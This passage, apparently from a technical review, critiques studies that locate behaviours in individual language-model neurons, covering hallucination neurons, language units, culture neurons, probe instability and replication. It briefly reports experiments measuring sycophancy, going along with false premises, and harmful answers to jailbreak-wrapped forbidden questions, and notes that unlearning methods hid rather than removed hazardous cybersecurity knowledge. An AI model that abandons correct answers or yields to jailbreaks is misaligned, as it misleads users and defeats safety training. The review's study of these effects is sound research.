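The H-Neurons study by Gao and colleagues (the H stands for "hallucination") has the most evidence on prediction. They had the model answer questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that it got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without ever saying it didn't know. GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that stated the answer.

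They scored each neuron's contribution by dividing the length of the vector it adds by the length of the feed-forward block's total output. In the earlier three-coordinate example, the neuron adds (1, 0, −2) and the whole block adds (1, 1, −1), so the score is √5 / √3, or about 1.29. The score can exceed 1 because neurons partly cancel each other. In a real model, with thousands of neurons in a layer, it is usually tiny. It measures how much a neuron adds, but not whether that favours the right answer.

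The sparse probe had to distinguish the answer words of hallucinated responses from the answer words of correct responses and from the surrounding words in both. This should exclude neurons that respond to factual claims in general. Gao and colleagues called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. They made up less than 0.1% of the neurons in each of the six models. The table gives the probe's accuracy in detecting hallucinations, followed by the accuracy of a probe that used the same number of random neurons.

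| Model | H-Neurons per thousand | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.35 | 78.4% / 61.7% | 75.5% / 59.4% | 91.1% / 80.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.01 | 81.0% / 61.1% | 69.5% / 52.8% | 86.6% / 57.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 76.9% / 62.0% | 71.0% / 56.0% | 71.9% / 56.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 83.6% / 65.2% | 72.0% / 61.8% | 95.9% / 58.2% |
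| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 70.1% / 56.1% | 66.0% / 52.9% | 43.1% / 50.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 82.7% / 68.4% | 74.3% / 66.9% | 96.7% / 69.6% |

On questions about real things, including a third set drawn from Wikipedia, H-Neurons beat random neurons by 7 to 20 points in every model. The probe was trained only on TriviaQA, so its success on biomedical questions is impressive. The last column covers questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine. On these questions, the about nine neurons from Llama-3.1-8B did worse than both random neurons and chance.

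The contrast dataset allows another explanation. Its right and wrong answers come from different questions, and the questions that a model always gets wrong are probably about more obscure subjects. A neuron that responds to obscurity would therefore help the probe on this dataset and on others. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would control for obscurity, but Gao and colleagues excluded every question on which the model's ten answers varied.

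To find out what the neurons do, they multiplied the activations by factors from 0 (a full mask) to 3. They then ran four tests of what they call over-compliance, or satisfying the user at the expense of truth, safety or integrity:

- FalseQA asks questions with false premises, such as one about a cat's feathers, and counts how often the model goes along with them.
- FaithEval gives the model a passage of fabricated information and counts how often it picks the answer that the passage supports.
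- Sycophancy challenges the model's answers and counts how often it abandons a correct one.
- Jailbreak wraps 390 forbidden questions in prompts that try to get round the model's safety training and counts the harmful responses.

Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four. The average slope was about 3.03 in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit, going from 0 to 3 adds about seven to nine points. The curves weren't always smooth, and in Gemma-3-4B sycophancy rose and then fell as the factor increased.

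Together, the four tests are some evidence against the explanation that large activations simply damage the model. A damaged model would probably abandon more correct answers and might miss more false premises. But it should also be worse at finding the answer that a passage supports and at writing usable instructions for a crime. Compliance generally rose on those tests too.

However, Gao and colleagues chose all four tests to measure over-compliance, so agreement among them shows how broad the effect is, but not how specific. They report no test of an unrelated ability, such as arithmetic or grammar, while scaling the neurons. Their closest check came when they set the strength of the probe's sparsity penalty. They looked for a set of neurons that detected hallucinations well and whose suppression left the TriviaQA score high. This selection makes severe general damage less likely, but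 the score can't serve as an independent control because it helped to choose the neurons.

The original study also doesn't report scaling random neurons, so it falls slightly short even of showing *influence*. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* later made that comparison and found that suppressing H-Neurons had a larger effect than suppressing random ones. There is little evidence that H-Neurons are necessary for over-compliance, because it changes by degrees, or that they are sufficient for it, because nobody ran the model on these neurons alone.

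Gao and colleagues still conclude that the neurons "encode a general disposition toward compliant answer generation", which comes close to claiming that the neurons store a tendency. They add that models acquire the neurons in pre-training, because probes trained on the finished chat models also detected hallucinations in the corresponding base models. This is good evidence that the signal existed before the models learned to follow instructions. But the probes again show only that the neurons' activity predicts hallucinations, which it could do without the neurons storing the tendency behind them.

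### Losing language and everything that depends on it

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) adapted a test that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of a person's brain. They recorded activations in 18 models as they processed 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words. They ranked the units by how much more active they were on the sentences, then zeroed between 0.125% and 1% of the units in ten of the models.

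With the top 1% of units zeroed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", whereas with a random 1% zeroed, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Zeroing just the top 0.125% caused a large drop across three language benchmarks, with a standardised effect size of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units.

These units were coordinates of the residual stream at the end of each layer, not feed-forward neurons. Llama-3-8B has 131,072 of them (32 layers × 4,096 coordinates). Zeroing one erases everything the layers up to that point have added to it, so masking 1% of these coordinates may do far more damage than masking 1% of the feed-forward neurons.

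The comparison with random units shows that the masked units influence the model's output, and the gibberish suggests that they are close to necessary for producing language. Neither result shows that they are specific to language. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model that can't understand its input can't do any task that comes in words. Scores on an arithmetic benchmark would therefore collapse along with scores on the grammar benchmark, even if the units had nothing to do with arithmetic. Masking some units causes this collapse on every task, whatever contrast the researchers used to find them.

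AlKhamissi and colleagues have indirect evidence of specificity. On new material, the units were more active for sentences than for equations, computer code or random characters, though this doesn't show what the model loses without them. Within one of the benchmarks, masking did much more harm to judging grammar and sentiment than to two tests of inference. The researchers suggest that the inference tests may rely more on other units. The difference could also be a floor effect, if the models were already close to guessing on those tests before masking.

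Narrower abilities should be easier to separate, because a model that lost them could still read the control questions. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning and theory-of-mind units with the same two contrasts that Jamaa and colleagues used. For reasoning, they expected masking the top 1% of units to do more harm on harder questions from a mathematics benchmark, but only three of ten models clearly showed this pattern. For theory of mind, they counted four of ten models that showed the expected effect.

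Even the three positive results for reasoning are weak evidence, because mild general damage can lower scores more on hard questions than on easy ones. Masking random units doesn't control for this, since it barely damages the model. A better control would be a mask that lowers scores on the easy questions by the same amount. AlKhamissi and colleagues also appear to have sorted the models by result before testing each group for significance, and a group chosen for showing an effect will tend to show it in the test. Jamaa and colleagues, who tested more models, found that the selected units had no advantage over random ones.

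### Using every task as a control for the others

Researchers can test specificity much better by finding a separate set of neurons for each of many similar tasks and trying every mask on every task. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, did this with cultures. They used a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images, sorted into 25 cultural groups, mostly by country and language. One image shows tilgul, an Indian sweet. All the questions were in English, so that the search wouldn't just find neurons for different languages. They used half of the questions to choose neurons and the other half to test the masks.

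Their best selection method scores each neuron by the gap between its highest firing rate for any culture and its second highest. If a neuron fires on 12% of tokens in the Bulgarian questions, 7% in the Irish ones and less elsewhere, it scores five points as a candidate for Bulgaria. A neuron with similarly high rates for every culture scores close to zero. For each culture, they zeroed the top-scoring 1% of neurons. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

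| Model | Questions from the same culture | Questions from other cultures | Random neurons masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −5.52 | −0.64 | −0.19 |
| Pangea-7B | −4.33 | −0.72 | +1.02 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −1.39 | −0.63 | −0.50 |

Differences in difficulty can't easily explain the gap between the first two columns. Each culture's questions are the target for one mask and a control for the others, so hard and easy questions count in both columns, as do strong and weak masks. Without selective neurons, a gap like this would require that the strongest masks happened to target the question sets that are easiest to disrupt. A single culture's result is noisy, since a fall of 5.5 points on 150 questions is only about eight answers, but the averages for Qwen and Pangea are fairly convincing.

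Zhao and colleagues also counted how many answers changed, whether or not accuracy changed. In Qwen, a culture's own mask changed 12.6% of the answers for that culture. Masks for other cultures changed 4.3%, slightly less than the 4.7% changed by a random mask. When they instead masked the neurons that fired most often for a culture, accuracy rose by about one point, but 17% of the answers changed. Researchers who measured only accuracy on their control benchmark could have concluded that such a mask did nothing.

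A mask might also lower a model's score by stopping it from answering in the required format, without affecting its cultural knowledge. Zhao and colleagues saw no widespread formatting failure. The masked models still chose from the options, and with the more selective masks they tended to choose plausible wrong answers.

This design therefore shows both influence and specificity in two models, but the support is much weaker in LLaVA, where the gap is only 0.76 points. It doesn't show that the neurons are necessary in any of the models. Qwen's accuracy was around 60% for a typical culture, so it could still answer most of the questions it could answer before. They may not be the only suitable neurons either. A different selection method, which compared a culture's firing rate with the average across cultures, produced a fall of 4.64 points in Qwen while choosing few neurons from the central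 layers.

Zhao and colleagues infer that models encode cultural knowledge at least partly in local sets of neurons. But the neurons might instead help the model recognise where a picture comes from, with the knowledge about sweets or festivals stored elsewhere. Naming the country in the question could test this. If the masked model's accuracy then recovered, it must still have had the knowledge.

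Li and colleagues also tested each task's mask on the other tasks, but found that much of the damage was shared. Their four tasks were classifying names in a sentence, identifying types of phrase, judging sentiment and answering commonsense questions. Each question had four options, which they presented in three orders to reduce the effect of lucky guesses. They modified integrated gradients to measure a neuron's effect on the probability of the right option relative to the wrong ones. They used only five example questions per task to select 100 "good" neurons that helped the model and 100 "bad" ones that hindered it.

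Li and colleagues degraded performance by zeroing good neurons and doubling the activations of bad ones, changing 100 neurons in total. Only the zeroing is masking, but on its own it lowered LLaMA 2-7B's accuracy by an average of 42.1% of its original value, compared with 51.4% for the combination. The combined figure is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues reported the best result from several ratios of good to bad neurons.

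They also found neurons that appeared in the sets for more than one task. The table gives approximate accuracies for LLaMA 2-7B, converted from their percentages. Guessing would give an accuracy of 25%.

| Task | Before | Task's own neurons changed | Shared neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 60% | 28% | 34% |
| Phrases | 43% | 28% | 29% |
| Sentiment | 56% | 19% | 30% |
| Commonsense | 56% | 28% | 38% |

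Changing the task's own neurons, a tiny set, lowered the model's accuracy to roughly the guessing rate, or below it for sentiment, while changing random neurons caused no loss. But changing 100 shared neurons caused most of the same loss on all four tasks. Someone who studied only one task would have missed this and had an excellent case for localisation. In Baichuan 2-7B, the shared neurons caused nearly all of the loss, lowering accuracy by an average of 53.0%, compared with 54.2% for the tasks' own neurons. In the larger LLaMA 2-13B, the figures were 14.5% and 33.0%.

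Li and colleagues found selective loss once they excluded the neurons shared between tasks. Masking the remaining neurons mainly harmed the task they came from and had weaker effects on the other three. The exclusion helps produce this pattern because it removes any neuron that ranked highly for two of the four tasks, but it does not guarantee that masking the remaining neurons will do any damage. Trying the four masks on a fifth task, which played no part in the exclusion, would be a fairer test of specificity.

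Another of their results is harder to explain by the exclusion. When they reversed the intervention, doubling good neurons and zeroing bad ones, changes that improved commonsense answers could worsen sentiment judgements, and vice versa. If both tasks drew on one general ability, strengthening it should have improved both.

Their design shows influence, comes close to showing necessity, and shows specificity within a group of four tasks. It doesn't show that a task needs only 100 neurons. On commonsense questions, changing 500 neurons did hardly more damage than changing 100, but the model was already close to guessing after 100, so its performance couldn't fall much further.

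### Whether a neuron is a meaningful unit

Naming neurons after a culture or a task makes sense only if individual neurons have fairly stable functions. For years, many researchers doubted this because of superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept with a combination of neurons and reuses those neurons for unrelated concepts. Masking a set of neurons would then remove small parts of many concepts, and a selective loss might reflect the choice of benchmarks more than what the neurons do.

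In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, an interpretability research company, had helped to find some of the original examples. The most famous was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape they share.

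He thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things do so because they grew offshoots during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. If a neuron's two poles have different jobs, zeroing the neuron removes both.

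Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation can be and still count. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

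In the companion paper, published in November, Tigges and colleagues test the idea more directly. They had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a short description of what each one does. A second model that saw only the description could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. They also used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulated activations reversed 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron that this method could have reversed.

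Simulating a neuron's activations from a description of what it responds to is more informative than masking the neuron. Masking shows that performance drops without the neuron, while a successful simulation shows that the description captures much of what the neuron contributes. A study of culture-sensitive neurons could replace their activations with ones predicted from "fires on Indian food" and check whether the model recovers the correct answers it lost under masking.

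Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it found the fewest of the most active neurons that could be kept on each token without raising prediction loss by more than 2.9%, the increase in the original paper. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number rose in all four families of models that don't use mixture-of-experts, though only 1.4-fold in one of them.

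Part of the sparsity in the original paper also came from the model's architecture. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised feed-forward blocks ("experts") and to one shared block. Tigges and colleagues left the shared block unmasked. When inneratom-ai included it in the count, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced this to 12%.

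These counts don't refute localisation, because they cover everything the model needs to predict the next token, and a few of those neurons could still decide whether a particular behaviour occurs. But the counts make it implausible that those few are sufficient for the behaviour in the everyday sense. A few dozen neurons may determine which of two answers the model gives, but it needs hundreds of thousands of others on the same token to produce either one.

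Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress many features into the residual stream but not into the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, zeroing a neuron would affect fewer features than zeroing a coordinate of the residual stream. That would be another reason for caution about AlKhamissi and colleagues' language units.

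Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about password cracking and one about the Gospels. It adds "John" in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

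This supports the view that neurons have intelligible functions, but it is hard to claim that the same neuron is where the model stores a fact, because masking it might harm answers about both the Bible and computer security. A study that tested only one of these topics would mislabel it. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent concepts related to that fact. This evidence suggests that facts are spread across many neurons but still interpretable, which differs from the original account of knowledge neurons.

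In the companion post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, even though the models' scores had fallen on the target benchmark, as they would under a successful mask.

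## Repeating the search with other datasets

If a small set of neurons holds a capability, a second search with different questions that test the same capability should find those neurons again. Masking the neurons from the first search should also lower scores on the second set of questions. Checking either prediction takes more than one dataset, and researchers who have used several have often found different neurons with each.

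### Choosing and testing neurons on the same questions

The easiest way to repeat the search is to use new questions from the same benchmark. Researchers who skip this step risk circular analysis, in which they choose neurons for their effect on certain questions and then measure the effect on those same questions.

Some of the neurons that help most with a particular set of 100 questions do so by chance. A neuron that makes the model slightly more likely to answer "B", for example, will look useful if "B" is right unusually often in the sample.

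Masking many neurons that seem helpful only by chance can have a large combined effect. Suppose that a model has 459,000 neurons, and that each raises or lowers the logit margin by about 0.1 on any one question but has an average effect of zero over all possible questions. Over a sample of 100 questions, a typical neuron's average effect is about 0.01 up or down (0.1 / √100). The 459 neurons that seem most helpful, the top 0.1%, each raise the margin by about 0.034 on average. If the effects add, masking all 459 lowers the average margin on those 100 questions by nearly 16, enough to make almost every answer wrong. On new questions, the average effect of masking the same neurons is close to zero.

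Masking 459 random neurons has an average effect close to zero on both sets of questions. A comparison with random neurons therefore wouldn't reveal the mistake and would make the false result look more convincing.

The remedy is to choose the neurons with some of the questions and test the mask on the rest, which is called held-out selection. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita did this for arithmetic in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026). For each operation and prompt format, they collected 200 prompts that the model answered correctly, chose neurons with 100 of them and tested the mask on the other 100. Because the model had answered every test prompt correctly, masking any neurons could only lower its score, so they still needed to mask random neurons for comparison.

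However, held-out questions share the quirks of their benchmark. If "B" is the right answer too often throughout the benchmark, a neuron that favours "B" will also pass the held-out test. Catching this requires a different dataset.

### A neuron whose meaning changed with the text

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) was an early warning about relying on one dataset. It examined what individual neurons in BERT, an older Google language model, respond to. These "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of the final layer's output, not feed-forward neurons. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through the model and read the ten sentences from each source that activated a neuron most.

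Among Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, it responded most to sentences that began with a date. In novels, it responded most to sentences about characters taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Someone who saw only one of these lists would have formed a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron does.

Neuron 221 wasn't unusual. Annotators read groups of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the groups of top sentences, but in only 14% of the random groups. Across the four sources, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

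Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed this mainly to the datasets. BERT places sentences from different sources in different regions of its internal space, so the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly come from a different region in each dataset. Nearby sentences also tend to resemble each other, which is why some pattern nearly always appears. Random directions in the space produced patterns about as often as neurons did.

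Some meanings did stay the same across sources. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened within a single source for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. It happened in all four sources for 1.9% of pairs, a small share but far more than chance would produce.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the problem may be milder for neurons that promote a specific next word, especially when the test sentences come from a varied collection. But it acknowledges that a neuron might still fire most strongly in only one kind of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts Goodfire had used to support its recent claims that most neurons have one main job. The post suggests testing the claims on gibberish,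 jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

Masking studies generally label neurons according to the contrast dataset used to find them. A neuron that distinguishes right from wrong answers to trivia questions is called a "hallucination neuron", although it may do something else in other text.

### Five checks on the H-Neurons

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search for H-Neurons and checked the results in five ways. They applied Gao and colleagues' method to two models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical version MedGemma 4B, each with 348,160 feed-forward neurons. They used 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, the biomedical dataset BioASQ, and NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine.

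As in the original study, Cavus and colleagues trained a sparse probe on questions that a model got right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten. But they counted refusals as wrong answers, whereas Gao and colleagues had excluded questions on which the model said it didn't know. The probes that Cavus and colleagues trained may therefore partly detect refusals.

They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen right one. Chance is 0.5. Gemma's probes scored 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open, and MedGemma's scored slightly less on each. So the finding that a few neurons can predict hallucinations held up. The claim that the new results exceed the original ones is less secure, because it compares how far AUROC exceeds chance with the original gains in accuracy over random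 neurons.

The five checks, which they propose as a minimum standard for claims of this kind, are:

- whether each selected neuron correlates strongly with any unselected one
- whether the search finds the same neurons when the training data change slightly
- whether a different kind of probe ranks the same neurons highly
- whether masking the neurons does more than masking random neurons from the same layers
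- whether searches on other datasets and models find the same neurons

The table gives Gemma's results for the first three. The TriviaQA column comes from a second run of the search, which selected ten neurons instead of nine. Overlap is the number of neurons that two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Check | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected one | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
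| Average overlap between searches on resampled data | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons that the other probe also ranks highly | 1 of 10 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 4 |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close match among the neurons that the probe left out. To test how stable the selection was, the researchers drew new training sets at random from the original one, so that some examples appeared twice and others not at all. An overlap of 0.47 between two sets of ten neurons means that they share about six, so the search replaced about four of the ten even though the questions came from the same pool.

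### Why a sparse probe picks one neuron from a group

This instability follows from the L1 penalty, which makes the probe sparse. The probe multiplies each neuron's reading by a weight and adds up the results to get a hallucination score. Training looks for weights that predict well while keeping the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the weights' sizes, low.

Suppose neurons A and B always give the same reading, and the best score uses twice that reading. The probe can put a weight of 2 on A, 2 on B, or 1 on each. All three options make the same predictions and have the same penalty of 2, so nothing in the data favours one over another.

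If B's readings happen to be 5% larger in the training sample, a weight of about 1.9 on B has the same effect as a weight of 2 on A. The penalty is then smallest when all the weight is on B, so A gets a weight of exactly zero. In another sample, A's readings might be slightly larger, and B would drop out instead. The list of selected neurons would change completely, but the predictions would hardly change. The statisticians Zou and Hastie described this behaviour in 2005, before anyone applied the method to language models.

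An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights instead. A weight of 2 on one neuron adds 4 to the penalty, while a weight of 1 on each adds only 2, so training splits the weight between them. Even if B's readings were 5% larger, the weights would be about 0.95 and 1.00. Cavus and colleagues trained an L2 probe, and its highest-ranked neurons included only 3 of the 22 that the L1 probe had selected. One would expect so little overlap if the L1 probe had picked single neurons from groups of similar ones.

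The correlations show that other neurons could replace the selected ones in a probe, but not that they could do so in the model. The probe uses only the size of each neuron's contribution, and two neurons whose contributions are large at the same time can still add quite different vectors to the residual stream. As a next step, Cavus and colleagues suggest masking the closely correlated neurons, which would show whether they have the same effect as the selected ones.

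### Different neurons, but probes that transfer

The searches on the three datasets found partly different neurons. In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ sets shared four neurons, an overlap of 0.29. That is far more than chance would produce, since random sets of ten and eight neurons would almost never share one. The TriviaQA and NQ-Open sets shared one neuron, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open sets shared none, so no neuron appeared in all three. One neuron in layer 16 appeared in Gemma's TriviaQA and BioASQ sets and in MedGemma's BioASQ set. The two models are closely related, so this doesn't show that unrelated models would share it.

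The probes nevertheless worked on each other's datasets. Each row of this table gives the AUROC of one Gemma probe.

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

The NQ-Open probe shared no neurons with the BioASQ probe but scored 0.809 on BioASQ. The TriviaQA probe scored slightly higher on NQ-Open than NQ-Open's own probe, although that probe's score had varied from 0.628 to 0.702 between runs. The probes probably work on other datasets because many neurons carry the same signal and each search picks a few of them.

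The transfer is less useful in practice than these figures suggest. AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks wrong answers above right ones. When the BioASQ probe labeled each answer in the other two datasets as right or wrong, its balanced accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing.

This means that finding different neurons on two datasets doesn't necessarily indicate two mechanisms, and that a probe that works on both may not have found where a mechanism is. We also don't know what the shared signal is, and it could still be the obscurity of the questions.

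### What masking did in the replication

Cavus and colleagues masked the selected neurons in two of the six combinations of model and dataset, using 500 held-out questions and five runs. The table gives the proportion of correct answers.

| Condition | Gemma on TriviaQA | MedGemma on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| Selected neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
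| Random neurons set to zero | 0.482 | 0.504 |

On TriviaQA, zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, while zeroing random neurons lowered it by 1.4, a difference of five questions in 500. On BioASQ, zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while zeroing random ones raised it by 1.8. Since zeroing random neurons changed the BioASQ score by twice as much, the 0.9-point fall is weak evidence that the selected neurons matter for that task.

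Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons, citing p-values below 0.001 for TriviaQA and of 0.026 for BioASQ. But those tests compare the masked model with the unmasked one, not with the model in which they masked random neurons. Also, if these neurons caused hallucinations, masking them should have made the answers more accurate, but it made them less accurate, and so did doubling them. This looks more like slight general damage, which the researchers acknowledge they can't rule out because they didn't test any unrelated ability.

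### Changing the subject or the type of answer

The three datasets in the replication all ask short factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested a wider range of datasets on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: trivia, legal cases, the sentiment of financial news, school science, moral judgements and the detection of vulnerable code. On average, their probes had an AUROC of 0.783 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. The code probes hardly worked even on code (0.585), so their failure on other datasets isn't informative. The gap remains when code is left out, with averages of 0.823 and 0.590.

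Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucinations in different subjects involve different neurons. However, their datasets also differ in the type of answer. The trivia questions have free-text answers, the legal questions offer five options, the science questions offer four, the financial ones have three possible answers, and the moral and code ones have two. The probes transferred best between law and science, with an AUROC of 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. They suggest that this is because both subjects need structured logical reasoning. But these are also the only two multiple-choice datasets, so the probes may have detected something about choosing an option.

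Some probes did much worse than chance. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, the code probe had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions, so it usually gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi see this as a sign of opposing mechanisms. A bias towards one answer could also explain it. If a model answers "yes" too often about code, most of its wrong answers will be "yes", and a neuron that is active whenever the model answers "yes" will predict errors. But if the model answers "no" too often about morality, the same neuron will predict correct answers.

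The replication by Cavus and colleagues supports an explanation based on the type of answer, because the TriviaQA probe still scored 0.868 when the subject changed from trivia to medicine but the type of answer stayed the same. A direct test would vary the subject and format of the questions one at a time.

Comparing datasets also requires a baseline from repeating the search on the same dataset. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained their probes with different random seeds, the sets of neurons overlapped by only 0.467 on average. An overlap of 0.4 between law and science would therefore be nearly as high as could be expected from this method, even if the model used exactly the same neurons for both subjects.

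They also masked the neurons in three of the models, using 200 held-out questions per subject. Zeroing the neurons changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points on the subject they came from and by 0.01 on other subjects. Neither tripling them nor changing random neurons had a much larger effect. The neurons predicted wrong answers but had no detectable influence on them. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' result, which was an effect on a different behaviour, over-compliance.

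### A mask that works in one direction

Applying a mask from one benchmark to another can reveal more than comparing lists of neurons. Ying, Lin and colleagues (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2025) did this with ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science, and GSM8K, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. They scored each neuron by how much its output directly raised the logits of the words in the model's answers, then masked the highest-scoring neurons in each layer. A caption identifies the model as Llama-3-8B, but the text attributes the result to OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

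Each mask covered only 0.1% to 0.2% of neurons. Masking the neurons found with ARC hurt performance on both benchmarks, while masking those found with GSM8K hurt performance on GSM8K but hardly affected ARC. Random masks did much less damage.

Ying and colleagues explain this by saying that ARC requires a broader set of abilities, whereas GSM8K mainly tests arithmetic. This explains why masking the ARC neurons lowers the GSM8K score, but not why masking the GSM8K neurons doesn't lower the ARC score. If the ARC neurons matter for GSM8K because both benchmarks require reading, a search with GSM8K should have found the reading neurons too, and masking them should have lowered the ARC score.

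The scoring method might explain why it didn't. Answers to GSM8K problems contain a lot of working, so neurons that help to write digits and equals signs will score highly. If the researchers mask a fixed share of neurons, these arithmetic neurons may leave little room for more general ones. Answers to ARC questions contain less arithmetic, which leaves more room for general neurons. In that case, the pattern would reflect which neurons scored high enough to be masked, and both benchmarks might still depend on the same general neurons.

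General damage could also produce the whole pattern. A GSM8K answer is wrong if any step is wrong. If a mask lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 95%, accuracy on problems with 20 steps falls from 82% to 36%, while accuracy on a question with one step falls only from 99% to 95%. So if the GSM8K mask does mild damage to everything, it will lower the GSM8K score but barely lower the ARC score. If the ARC mask does more severe damage, it will lower both. To rule this out, the GSM8K mask would have to harm GSM8K more than the ARC mask does.

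Ying and colleagues don't say whether they used separate questions to choose the neurons and to test the masks. Circular analysis may therefore exaggerate the damage that each mask does to its own benchmark. But it can't explain why the ARC mask lowers the GSM8K score, since GSM8K questions weren't used to choose those neurons. The experiment's best-supported result is therefore that the ARC neurons are not specific to ARC.

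### Facts, capabilities and formats

In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing from repeated searches that capabilities can be localised but individual facts can't.

For facts, the researchers had GPT-4o reword each of 1,000 statements four times. They used the knowledge-neuron method to search GPT-J separately with each wording. The method selected about 15 neurons per prompt, and the sets for two wordings of the same fact overlapped by 37.3% on average (the paper's introduction gives 27.5%). For capabilities, they averaged each neuron's score over many questions. When they split 1,600 GSM8K problems into two groups and searched Llama 2-7B with each, the two sets of neurons overlapped by 96.4%. Overlap was also above 90% for datasets about emotions, code and film reviews.

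These two results aren't comparable, because averaging makes any measurement more stable. If a neuron's score varies randomly from prompt to prompt, averaging over 800 prompts reduces the variation by a factor of about 28, the square root of 800. A fair comparison would split hundreds of wordings of one fact into two halves, average over each half, and check whether the results agree. The 37% overlap is also well above chance. Two random sets of 15 neurons from a model with hundreds of thousands would almost never share any, whereas these shared about six. A search with one prompt seems to locate a fact imprecisely, but the fact may still have a location.

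Huang and colleagues' masking results are better evidence against fact neurons. Zeroing the selected neurons lowered the probability of the right answer for 72.4% of facts, but zeroing random neurons lowered it for 82.6%. Both figures count any fall in probability equally, however small.

The high overlap for capabilities shows that the search is reliable, but it doesn't show what the neurons do. The problems in GSM8K all require arithmetic, but they also share a style and a way of presenting answers. Any neuron that helps with the style will appear in both halves.

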